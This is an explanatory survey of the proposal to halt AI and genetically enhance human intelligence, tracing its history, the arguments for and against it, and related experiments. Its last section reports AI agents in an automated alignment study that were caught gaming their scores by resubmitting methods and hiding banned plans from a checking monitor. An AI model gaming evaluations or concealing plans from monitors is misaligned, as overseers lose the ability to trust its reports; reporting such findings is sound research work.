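# Slowing AI and Augmenting Human Intelligence: The Proposal, the Objections and the Evidence

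## What the proposal is and where it came from

Slowing AI while augmenting human intelligence is a proposal for avoiding catastrophe from superhuman artificial intelligence. Supporters want to slow AI development and use the time to make people smarter, in the hope that those people could then build superhuman AI safely or manage without it. A slowdown is any measure that delays more capable AI, from a short wait between one model and the next to an international halt. Intelligence augmentation, which some writers call "intelligence amplification" or "cognitive enhancement", is any method that raises people's ability to solve hard mental problems. The best-known advocates today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit.

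Supporters combine the two parts because each looks inadequate alone. After a pause without augmentation, people no more able than today's would face the same problem. Without a slowdown, AI might well arrive before augmentation could help, because the most promising methods are genetic and the children would have to grow up. tsvibt, who campaigns for research into genetic enhancement, argued in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (October 2024) that humans alive now cannot work out how to make an AI that leads to a good future. The work, tsvibt argued, will probably involve philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. tsvibt also wrote that "delaying AGI only helps if you have an out", meaning a plan for using the delay.

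Augmentation might also make a slowdown easier to sustain. People want advanced AI largely for benefits such as cures, cheap energy and cheap housing. Smarter humans could supply much of that themselves, and tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, expects this to weaken the motive for building advanced AI.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do the full range of human mental work. A superintelligence is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965 and called it an "ultraintelligent machine". The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) quotes the passage at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself a mental task, a machine that beat humans at every mental task could design a better machine, which could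 then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

That proviso is roughly what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people intend and value. Programming the right goals into an AI before it outgrows human control is hard because, as Muehlhauser and Helm write in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, people find it difficult to specify what they want.

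IQ is a score on a set of mental tests. Test makers scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. Someone with an IQ of 130 is therefore 2 SD above average. Scores follow a bell-shaped normal curve fairly closely, so we can use the curve to estimate how rare a given score is.

| IQ | SD above the mean | Share of people above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
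|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% (1 in 44) | 180 million |
| 145 | 3 | 0.13% (1 in 740) | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 0.003% (1 in 32,000) | 250,000 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 205 | 7 | 1 in 780 billion | most likely nobody |

The last two rows are calculated, and no test could confirm them, because test makers calibrate their tests on samples of a few thousand people. They matter because tsvibt's target is many people 7 SD above the mean. Going further would add risk for no clear need. IQ is a stand-in for what supporters want, which includes creativity, judgement and philosophical ability. tsvibt calls it "a very imperfect but measurable and sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability", and the proposal depends heavily on it being sufficient.

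Strong augmentation means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more, enough to take an average person to genius level. A 50-point gain (3.3 SD) would lift someone from 100 to 150, a score that about one person in 2,300 reaches unaided. That person would still be far below tsvibt's target, which someone could reach with a 50-point gain only by starting at 155.

Weak augmentation means a gain of a few IQ points. If everyone on Earth gained three, the normal curve implies that the number of people above 145 would nearly double. But tsvibt sets weak augmentation aside because the most able people alive would be only slightly more able than before. Getting rid of lead poisoning "should absolutely be a priority", but it would not raise the maximum human intelligence much.

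### The methods

Drugs change the chemistry of the brain, usually to improve wakefulness, attention or memory. Brain stimulation sends weak electric currents or magnetic pulses through the skull to make a region of the brain more or less active. A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer, reading the brain's signals or sending signals to it. Genetic methods select or edit DNA to give a child, or an adult's brain cells, more of the variants associated with high intelligence. Tools for thinking, such as the printing press, the search engine and mathematical proof, help people think better without altering the brain itself.

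tsvibt considers all of these and a few stranger ones, such as transplanting lab-grown neurons, and expects only germline engineering (changes to the genome a child is born with) to succeed. One candidate sits on the border between augmentation and AI. Brain emulation would scan a human brain and run it as software, which could then be sped up or altered. tsvibt warns that even a partial success might amount to a major advance towards AGI.

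### From Ashby to Engelbart

The first writers on amplified intelligence were interested in solving problems, not in protection against machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) observed that solving a problem is nearly always a matter of selection. For example, finding out how many apples John has in his sack means selecting the right number from all the possible ones. Selection can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equal options. It can also be amplified if it is done in two stages.

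Ashby's example is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting, up or down, 100 times a day, which makes 36,500 one-bit choices a year. Suppose the owner builds a thermostat whose design takes 1,000 bits of selection. The thermostat then makes all 36,500 choices, a gain of about 36 times. Some of the extra selection comes from the surroundings, because the thermostat responds to the water's temperature, and more comes from the makers of the parts, much as coal supplies the power that a crane driver merely directs. Ashby argued that genes do something similar when they build a brain that learns from the world and ends up better than the genes could have specified. If nature can amplify selection in this way, people can do it deliberately, and Ashby hoped they might build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

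Ashby developed the idea further the same year in the paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which the reading list *Intelligence augmentation* (1994) lists as part of a volume edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. On Ashby's account, a well-taught child and a superintelligent computer would both count as amplification, and the choice between smarter people and smarter machines had not yet come up.

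Four years later, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and think as no brain had thought before. Licklider had kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs, all of which a computer could take over. Yet Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate mental work in the distant future, and claimed only a "fairly long interim" for the partnership. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking of their own before 1980, which left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500."

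The engineer Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gave the subject its present name and a research programme. He defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He wanted to improve the whole system of a person together with artifacts, language, methods and training. One of his examples is a writing machine that lets its user rearrange old drafts quickly. Faster copying makes new ways of composing practical, and these in turn allow more complicated ways of working. Engelbart wanted researchers to pursue the quickest gains first and use their increased effectiveness to find the next ones.

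Engelbart credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier" and adopted it after some hesitation, warning that it did not imply any attempt to raise native intelligence. He thought intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's intellectual effectiveness. The modern proposal rests on nearly the opposite belief, that native ability is not enough for the problem that matters most, so Engelbart's programme gives it a vocabulary but little support.

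### From Vinge to the present proposal

Vinge's 1993 essay discussed augmentation and the danger from AI together. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and the human era to end shortly afterwards, possibly with human extinction. AI was one route to such intelligence, and another was what he called Intelligence Amplification, through computer networks and ever closer links between people and computers. He thought amplification was very likely "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI". He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind, so extending a working brain ought to be easier than finding out what a brain is and then building a machine equivalent to it. He suggested projects such as chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers and, much more speculatively, giving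 animal embryos electronic connections while their brains were still forming.

Vinge thought augmentation was promising and hoped it would prove safer than AI, but he admitted that he could not show this and doubted that augmentation was safe. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans also carry an evolutionary history of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might prove more benign than an enhanced human one. Vinge anticipated only part of the current proposal, which pairs augmentation with slowing AI. He rejected slowing AI, arguing that the advantages of automation were so great that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else developed it first.

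The principle that connects the two parts of the proposal comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. Even if nobody can stop a technology for good, people may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom used the term differential technological development for holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. A vaccine is worth far more if it arrives before the engineered virus than after it. Bostrom counted cognitive enhancement among the technologies to speed up, and found "a strong prima facie case" for pursuing them vigorously. *The Case for Radically Enhancing Humanity* reports this verdict and then questions it. Slowing AI while speeding up augmentation applies Bostrom's principle, but it works only if augmentation does reduce the hazards of other technologies.

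That became a running argument on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. In June of that year a member called Roko proposed enhancing intelligence to reduce the risk of human extinction, in a post that drew 244 comments. Many critics thought that smarter people would just be better at defending their false beliefs. Three days later Roko (2009) replied in *Cascio in The Atlantic, more on cognitive enhancement as existential risk mitigation* that smarter people tolerate fewer absurd beliefs, but the evidence was mostly correlational and commenters soon offered other explanations for it.

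In July 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested investing in augmentation while trying to delay AI, which is the present proposal in all but name. Yudkowsky was then on the other side and wanted to build a safe AI directly. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, doubted in September 2013 that a shortage of IQ was the real obstacle. The forum's list of posts on the subject, LessWrong's *Intelligence Amplification*, suggests that interest has grown a good deal since. Muehlhauser's post stands at 21 points, tsvibt's overview of 2024 at 304, and a post of February 2025 called "How to Make Superbabies" at 646. (The forum has changed how it weighs votes, so the scores are only a rough guide.)

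### Where the sides part

Many opponents of the proposal fear superhuman AI as much as its supporters do. They would rather put the effort into AI itself, and work on alignment with the people and tools already available. The two sides disagree about these questions:

- Can governments and companies slow AI for long enough, or was Vinge right that a ban only changes who builds it?
- Can drugs, brain stimulation, brain-computer interfaces or genetic methods produce strong augmentation, or only the weak kind?
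- Would the smarter people be grown, trained and at work before superhuman AI arrived?
- Would they make the world safer, or would some of them build dangerous AI sooner?
- Who would get the enhancement, and what would become of everyone else?

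## The case for slowing AI and making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe that alignment is solvable but too hard for present researchers to get right on the first attempt, and that a failed first attempt would kill everyone. In their view, an AI able to solve the problem for humanity would already be dangerous. People somewhat smarter than today's best scientists might solve it, and they would start out with ordinary human motives. They therefore want to halt AI development, enhance many researchers and give them years or decades to work.

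### Why present researchers might not be enough

Some problems may be too hard for the best scientists alive, or too hard to solve in the time available, and Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is one of them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) came to a similar view after about a decade of alignment research, much of it at MIRI. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic enhancement to help, he compares the task to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the moon in 15 years. He thinks the field has too little careful, original thinking, and that more money would not fix this.

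Today's researchers also have trouble telling a real solution from one that only looks right. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to alchemists. Nuclear physicists can turn lead into gold by knocking particles out of lead atoms. Knowing how to do that ought to feel different from believing in a mystical recipe, yet the alchemists reliably fooled themselves. Modern scientists still cling to pet theories until experiments refute them, and sometimes for years afterwards.

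A few people have succeeded with much less correction. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes but would know how far to trust their own ideas.

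History gives some reason to doubt this. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Both were about as able as people get, and neither saw that he was on the wrong track. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people smarter than Einstein, but they give no evidence that such people would be better at knowing the limits of their own ideas. That is a different ability from the one IQ tests measure, so raising IQ might not improve it much.

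Self-deception would matter less if researchers could learn from failure. tsvibt calls AGI a one-shot problem, because a serious mistake leaves nobody to try again. People who just want a powerful AI can learn from many harmless early failures, while people who want a safe one have to rely on theory and foresight to succeed the first time it matters. tsvibt concludes that extra brainpower helps good projects more than bad ones. This conclusion depends on the first dangerous system being sharply different from everything before it, because researchers could practise on weaker systems if those went wrong in the same ways.

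### Why not give the problem to an AI?

Many AI researchers agree that alignment looks very hard and hope that AI will do much of the work. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that succeeds where the best human researchers have failed must be smart enough to be dangerous. They also argue that nobody could train it directly for the job, because nobody has a set of correct answers to train it on or a reliable way to check a new proposal. The first objection would fail if an AI could be excellent at alignment research but poor at escaping control, and many people who favour working on AI directly are counting on that.

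Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make people smarter, because people come "pre-aligned". A modestly enhanced person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and other people could probably follow their reasoning. Enhanced researchers would only need to become able enough to design a safe superintelligence, rather than grow one with today's training methods, which leave even the developers unsure what they have made. They would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the same site, adds that people have some chance of telling who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. They have had far less practice judging an AI's character.

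The argument from shared motives works best for small changes to an ordinary brain. tsvibt worries much more about brain emulation, because researchers would have to use trial and error to fill in whatever they did not understand. He expects the structures beneath the cortex, which have a lot to do with what people value, to be among the hardest to model. An emulated person might therefore think well but have strange values. Genetic enhancement carries less of this risk because the person still has a human brain and a human childhood.

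### The halt has to come first

Yudkowsky and Soares write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it can't run alongside AI development. Even if medical AI helped someone produce people well beyond Einstein's level while the race went on, those people probably still couldn't design a safe superintelligence faster than the rest of the industry could build an unsafe one. They want the AI companies to shut down first, naming Meta AI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

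They also invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt, saying the argument over whether to ban or subsidise enhancement can wait until the immediate danger has passed. They describe augmentation as the most promising of several things to do after a halt, but call its prospects very uncertain and recommend looking into other routes. So if augmentation proved hopeless, their case for a halt would still stand, though the halt would need some other way to end.

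tsvibt makes more of that last point. "But what is a pause for?" he asks in the *FAQ*. He expects a ban to stop some dangerous research but probably not all of it, and compares relying on one to bailing out a leaking boat. Somebody also has to patch the hull. He works out what the patching is worth as follows. Suppose a ban would last 30 years, and enhanced people would be ready to make the world safe in 35. That leaves five years with no protection. Getting those people ready a year sooner removes one of the five, and so does making the ban last a year longer, so the two are worth the same.

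He hopes the enhanced people would do more than solve alignment. They might find ways to keep a stronger ban in force, improve how societies make decisions, or develop better methods of augmentation. People want an aligned AGI, tsvibt argues, because they need more intelligence than they have. If they could enhance themselves enough, they might not need the AGI.

### Wei Dai's version

In 2011, Wei Dai proposed investing in augmentation and delaying AI. He assumed that sooner or later either someone will create a greater-than-human intelligence or civilisation will collapse. Whether to aim for safe AI directly or enhance people first then depends on how hard safe AI is to build. If it took at least ten people with IQs of 200, for example, there would be little point in starting with the AI.

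Wei Dai thought people were at best just barely smart enough to build an unsafe superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if the same ability were enough to build a safe one. He also supposed that the risk of building an unsafe AI by accident first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, because less able people can't build one and very able people know how to avoid it. If so, a small gain in intelligence could make things worse. He wanted a large gain, through cloning or embryo selection, that would produce more people at von Neumann's level, which he put at an IQ of 180 or more.

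Wei Dai also argued that if augmentation went disastrously wrong, the future would more likely still be shaped in part by human values, whereas an unsafe AI might leave nothing that people care about. This is a point in favour of augmentation even if it is no more likely to succeed than building safe AI directly. But the values would be those of whoever ended up in power, and the result could still be a tyranny.

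Yudkowsky had already given the main reply, that waiting for augmentation could be fatal if AI is easier to build. He compared enhancing a brain to inflating a bird, and creating AI to building a 747. Wei Dai answered that trying to build safe AI could also be dangerous. If unsafe AI and augmentation were about equally hard, and safe AI much harder, the attempt would draw effort away from augmentation and help unsafe AI arrive first. Yudkowsky's old argument still holds for anyone who expects AI development to continue, which is one reason he now puts halting that development first.

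Wei Dai now favours a pause lasting decades, combined with augmentation. Deciding what to do with very powerful AI involves philosophical questions, such as what is valuable and how to recognise good reasoning about it. In his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expects most of these questions to be far from settled when advanced AI arrives, and counts this as an additional reason to pause. He doubts that AI can safely answer them first, because only humans can judge whether an answer in philosophy is progress, and satisfying those judges may be easier for an AI than being right.

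The philosopher William MacAskill, who also favours slowing AI, disagreed with him about how long a pause is worth having. MacAskill expects the benefit of extra time to fall quickly as a pause gets longer. On his assumptions, stretching the final rush to superintelligence from six months to a year is worth at least as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and is far easier to achieve. Wei Dai replied with a formula in which the chance of solving a problem after a pause of x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), so the chance of failure starts at a half and halves every decade. If four such problems must all be solved, and their outcomes are independent, the chance of success is the chance of solving one raised to the fourth power.

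| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade adds half as much as the first. With four, it adds slightly more than the first (27 percentage points against 25), and the gains shrink only after that. These numbers are invented, and MacAskill would object that solving three problems out of four may be worth a good deal. Wei Dai also expected later years to count because each generation of enhanced people who grew up during the pause would speed up the work. Without them, researchers would solve the easier problems early and get less and less out of each extra decade.

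### Seven standard deviations

tsvibt's target of many people 7 SD above the mean follows from his view that the present population can't do the job. A population of 8 billion should already include about eight people 6 SD above the mean, so he aims one step further. For a normal curve, the share of people more than z standard deviations above the mean is roughly

e^(−z²/2) ÷ (z × √(2π)).

With z = 7, this gives about 1.3 in a trillion, or one person in 780 billion, which tsvibt rounds to 1 in 10^12. Seven SDs of 15 points each add 105 points to the mean of 100, giving an IQ of 205. Among 8 billion people, the expected number with such a score is 0.01. Somewhat more than 100 billion people have ever been born, so most likely nobody in history has reached it.

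No IQ test could measure a score of 205, because test makers calibrate on too few people. A sample of 3,000 would contain about four people above 145 and most likely none above 160. A test maker would need a sample of about a trillion people to find out what performance corresponds to 205. In a second *FAQ*, on why he does not put weak augmentation first, tsvibt notes that practice also raises scores and that some people cheat. The 205 is best read as "well beyond anyone alive". Nobody knows whether the normal curve holds that far out, or how much better at philosophy such a person would be.

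The target is also far beyond what tsvibt expects from genetic selection with the data available in 2024, which he put at a little over 50 points. The rest would have to come from luck. If a group of children averaged 150 and varied as much as other people do, about one in 8,000 would exceed 205, so a million such children would include roughly 120 people at his target. This helps explain why he wants enhancement to be available on a large scale.

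Weak augmentation would be unlikely to produce even one such person. If everyone alive gained half an SD, or 7.5 points, the expected number of people above 205 would still be only about 0.3. It would have more effect at lower thresholds. tsvibt calculates that if a random tenth of the population gained half an SD, the number of people with IQs of 160 or more would grow to about 1.6 times its current size. That is some 160,000 extra people, but 800 million would have to be treated. A 50-point gain would put about a quarter of its recipients above 160, so treating around 600,000 people would have the same effect. tsvibt also believes that going from 130 to 160 does more for the world than going from 100 to 130, but he marks this claim "citation needed".

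### Could anyone trust the enhanced people?

tsvibt put his case to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, in *New cause area* (March 2026). One commenter replied that enhanced humans could be "unaligned" as well, since emotion, tribalism and bias drive people too. The commenter suggested giving free enhancement to people who also accepted some moral improvement, such as greater empathy, while admitting that it was unclear who should define improvement. Another doubted that children whose rich, driven parents had taught them they were superior would be immune to alignment problems.

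Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a power grab is a reasonable worry. Any group that builds a superintelligence might also serve its own interests instead of the public's. They expect this to be manageable if the people being made smarter are visibly altruistic to begin with, if their intelligence rises only slowly, and if they work in an institution with a well-designed structure and incentives. They think this would not necessarily be easy, but would be far more feasible than controlling an AI whose drives nobody understands.

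These conditions suit adults, because an institution can watch how they behave, pick the generous ones and enhance them a little at a time. Genetic enhancement of embryos, the only method tsvibt expects to work, makes the whole change at conception, before the child has any character to observe. The institution could still choose which of the children to employ once they grew up, but those it turned away would be just as able and could work for someone else.

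tsvibt relies on wide access instead. Most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, he argues, and strong majorities usually restrain the few who go against them. If only a small group had enhancement, its members might drift away from everyone else's morals, or an already deviant group might seize the technology. If enhancement were common, the majority would become more capable too. He also hopes that some of the many enhanced people would happen to have the wisdom and persistence that nobody knows how to add. That is a very different safeguard from a small, carefully chosen team, and it leaves most enhanced people outside any institution's control. Neither safeguard deals with the question of who would design the institution, or who would make sure that access really was wide.

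### What if present researchers are good enough?

The case depends on the claims that present researchers can't solve alignment and that enhanced ones could, and nobody has shown either. The evidence for the first claim is slow progress so far and the judgement of some experienced people in the field. tsvibt says a significant portion of alignment researchers share his pessimism, and complains that prominent optimists won't debate it. He also acknowledges that some of his arguments assume alignment is very difficult. In 2011, Wei Dai described his own view as a feeling he could only partly explain.

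Slow progress is weak evidence that a problem needs smarter people. Fermat's Last Theorem resisted mathematicians for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, without any enhancement of his intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that Wiles's first proof had a gap, which other mathematicians found and he repaired a year later. They fear that alignment researchers would have no one to catch such a mistake and no time to fix it.

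But if people can't recognise a real solution to alignment, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it is hard to test their view of how difficult the problem is. If a team announced that it had solved alignment, the two would say that overconfident researchers would announce the same thing. They might be right, but then hardly any result short of a working, safe superintelligence could prove them wrong.

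The second claim is no more secure than the first, because alignment might need people far smarter than augmentation can make them. In the March 2026 debate, tsvibt said he had become quite pessimistic about solving alignment at all. He was unsure whether enhanced people would help more by solving it or by finding some other way to make the world safe. His case now depends heavily on those other ways, which are much vaguer than solving alignment.

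### How small the effort is

Very few people work on strong augmentation. In the first *FAQ*, tsvibt asks readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the 3rd on accelerating augmentation. The numbers are rhetorical, but elsewhere he discusses how best to use a field of five full-time researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are not experts in the biology, use their website to invite biotechnologists, funders and policymakers to get in touch and be introduced to one another. Far more people work on the underlying science. Geneticists, stem-cell biologists and fertility doctors make progress for their own reasons, mostly to do with disease and infertility.

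tsvibt believes that an extra dollar now does much more good if it goes to augmentation or to a global ban on AGI research than if it goes to alignment research. He calls this a controversial opinion and suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. A critic on the forum replied that the research is complex, expensive and slow, with no obvious project for a donor to pay for. If that is right, the field is small for a good reason.

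The clearest sign of new money is a 2026 grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. The fund planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on it. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the fund planned to spend the same amount each on climate change and animal welfare, and $14 million to $28 million on its main round. Augmentation's share was therefore a tenth of the total. tsvibt is one of the people recommending grants, but he does not have the final say.

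The fund's reasons differ from those of Yudkowsky and Soares. It describes enhancement as a way for humans "to keep pace with AI", economically and ecologically, and does not require a halt. Applications closed on 8 July 2026, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November.

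## The case for putting the effort into AI instead

Most people who work on the danger from AI work on AI itself, and their first argument against waiting for smarter people is that AI is developing too quickly. A child takes about twenty years to grow up, while AI companies release better models every few months, and the models now help with the research. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of its leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the company rates the model's effect, compared with 2024, as equal to giving each of its researchers an extra, highly capable research engineer. If AI is going to arrive before the smarter people whatever happens, the argument goes, someone needs to make it safe.

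A safe superintelligence could probably also work out how to enhance people, much faster than people could and with fewer accidents. If augmentation came first, people would still have to build the safe AI. Safety researchers can also start work immediately without anyone's permission, whereas a slowdown needs governments and rival companies to agree.

Supporters of augmentation say that nobody understands a trained AI well enough to trust it. A commenter on LessWrong replied that nobody understands an enhanced brain that well either, so anyone who won't trust a complex system without understanding its inner workings should trust neither. Supporters answer that people have long practice at judging one another. That practice is a good reason to trust our judgment of someone slightly cleverer than Einstein, but a weaker one for the people 7 standard deviations above the mean whom tsvibt hopes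 for, because nobody has ever met such a person.

### Yudkowsky's argument of 2008

The fullest early statement of this position is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written for a book on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for a halt to AI development, called the goal "Friendly AI", which is roughly what people now call aligned AI.

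He took as his test case an extreme form of augmentation, in which someone scans a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then improves the copy. Scanning in that much detail would probably require machines that work atom by atom, and such machines could probably also build a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined. Neuroscientists would have had very detailed pictures of working brain circuits for some years before the first scan. Improving the copy would also require understanding how those circuits produce intelligence. Anyone with that hardware, those pictures and that understanding could already have built an AI. This is why he compared augmentation to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747. An engineer who knew enough to do that would know enough to build the airliner.

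The argument is much weaker against genetic methods. Farmers bred better cattle for centuries without understanding their biology, and a geneticist needs to know only which variants go with higher scores. Yudkowsky's other objections do apply to genetics. Biology is slow, regulators might forbid the experiments, and even geniuses need years to learn their trade. If enhancement stopped short of the human maximum, the effort might be better spent finding an extremely able person who is already alive. If it went further, the enhanced person might go mad or build a dangerous AI.

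He then argued that time spent on Friendly AI would do no harm if AI proved much harder than augmentation, but time spent waiting for augmented humans could be fatal if AI proved easier. He thought deliberately leaving Friendly AI alone would help only in a narrow range of cases. He was not confident that Friendly AI was the easier or safer of the two, and said he might switch jobs if someone found an augmentation method that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter.

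Nobody has found one, but Yudkowsky switched to favouring human enhancement anyway, mainly because he came to think alignment was much harder. In 2008 he thought that "mere fallible humans" could build a Friendly AI. In 2023 he told an interviewer that nobody would solve alignment within a few years, and that he hoped human enhancement would work. He had also favoured AI because engineers could design a machine for safety from the start, with wide margins for error, which evolution never did with the brain. But AI companies train systems whose workings they don't understand, which removes much of that advantage.

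Yudkowsky has also changed his view of halting AI, and now asks for an international halt. In the 2008 chapter, he wrote that stopping a technology altogether tends to need everyone's agreement, which he called impossible. In 2010, he, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce.

Yudkowsky has hardly changed his view that human enhancement is too slow to keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, he and Soares say we can't, and compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. So a reader who thinks a halt to AI is hopeless can still accept most of what he wrote in 2008.

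### Is intelligence what is missing?

Muehlhauser set out his doubts of 2013 in a post he described as quickly sketched. He considered five things that augmentation might do.

| What augmentation might do | Muehlhauser's verdict |
|---|---|
| Supply a large team with IQs above 200, if Friendly AI needs one | Probably not needed; people with IQs of 130 to 170 could do it in 50 to 150 years |
| Give Friendly AI researchers an advantage, if they kept the method secret | Looks "awfully hard" |
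| Speed up economic growth and science generally | Probably harmful, and one of the two points that matter most |
| Make people more rational, so that more of them see the danger | Probably no large benefit |
| Make AI progress depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware | True, but too small an effect to matter |

He allowed one exception on secrecy, for a method that carried, say, a 10 per cent chance of cancer and so might appeal only to people devoted to the cause. He also suspected that a world with a slower economy had a better chance of getting AI right, and wide use of augmentation would speed up everything, including AI.

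Muehlhauser's other main concern was philosophical skill. If able people failed at Friendly AI, he thought, it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves with IQ above about 140. He cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich, whose research shows that people can have high IQs without being rational, and said he knew too many people with high IQs who held absurd ideas about what an AI should maximise. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not measure philosophical skill at any level of IQ. He also saw a hopeful sign in atheism continuing to rise with IQ above 140, but a commenter pointed out that the study he linked to had only compared eminent scientists with ordinary ones.

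Other commenters defended augmentation. One argued that a pill adding 50 points to everyone's IQ would not by itself make the world more rational, but that people who had taken it would do better in a course on rationality. Another thought Muehlhauser had asked the wrong question. Perhaps a team with IQs of 150 could succeed, but this commenter said the question was how often such a team would be right when it believed it had succeeded, and whether a team with IQs of 200 would be right more often.

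Muehlhauser's estimate of 50 to 150 years assumed that researchers were working on the right problems and were not racing against people building unsafe AI, which he thought was strictly easier. That race is now under way, so anyone who accepts his figures should want a long slowdown even if augmentation is worthless. This makes his estimate hard to use as an argument for pressing ahead.

If the shortage is of judgement, AI may not supply it either. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. That is a reviewer's impression, but researchers have now tested how well AI does alignment research.

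### What AI can already do

The most favourable result comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each one, they set five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on a small open model.

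Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train the small model and wrote a short paper about it. A second AI checked the program for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the other four agents. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

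The score for a single test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A model that rose from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had three to five tests for each behaviour, and their overall score was the geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving the model on one test and neglecting the rest. The experimenters also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

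For all ten behaviours, the leading method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour when another AI tried to provoke it in open-ended conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for an idea.

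Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, which suggests that first attempts need a lot of correction. In a second, fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas gave the agents no measurable benefit.

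A smaller experiment is more directly relevant to the hope that each AI could align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet raised the model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the score covered only the same ten behaviours, and it came from the kind of audit on which Sonnet had been trying to improve the model's results.

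A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), though it may have missed others. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI that checked proposals. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

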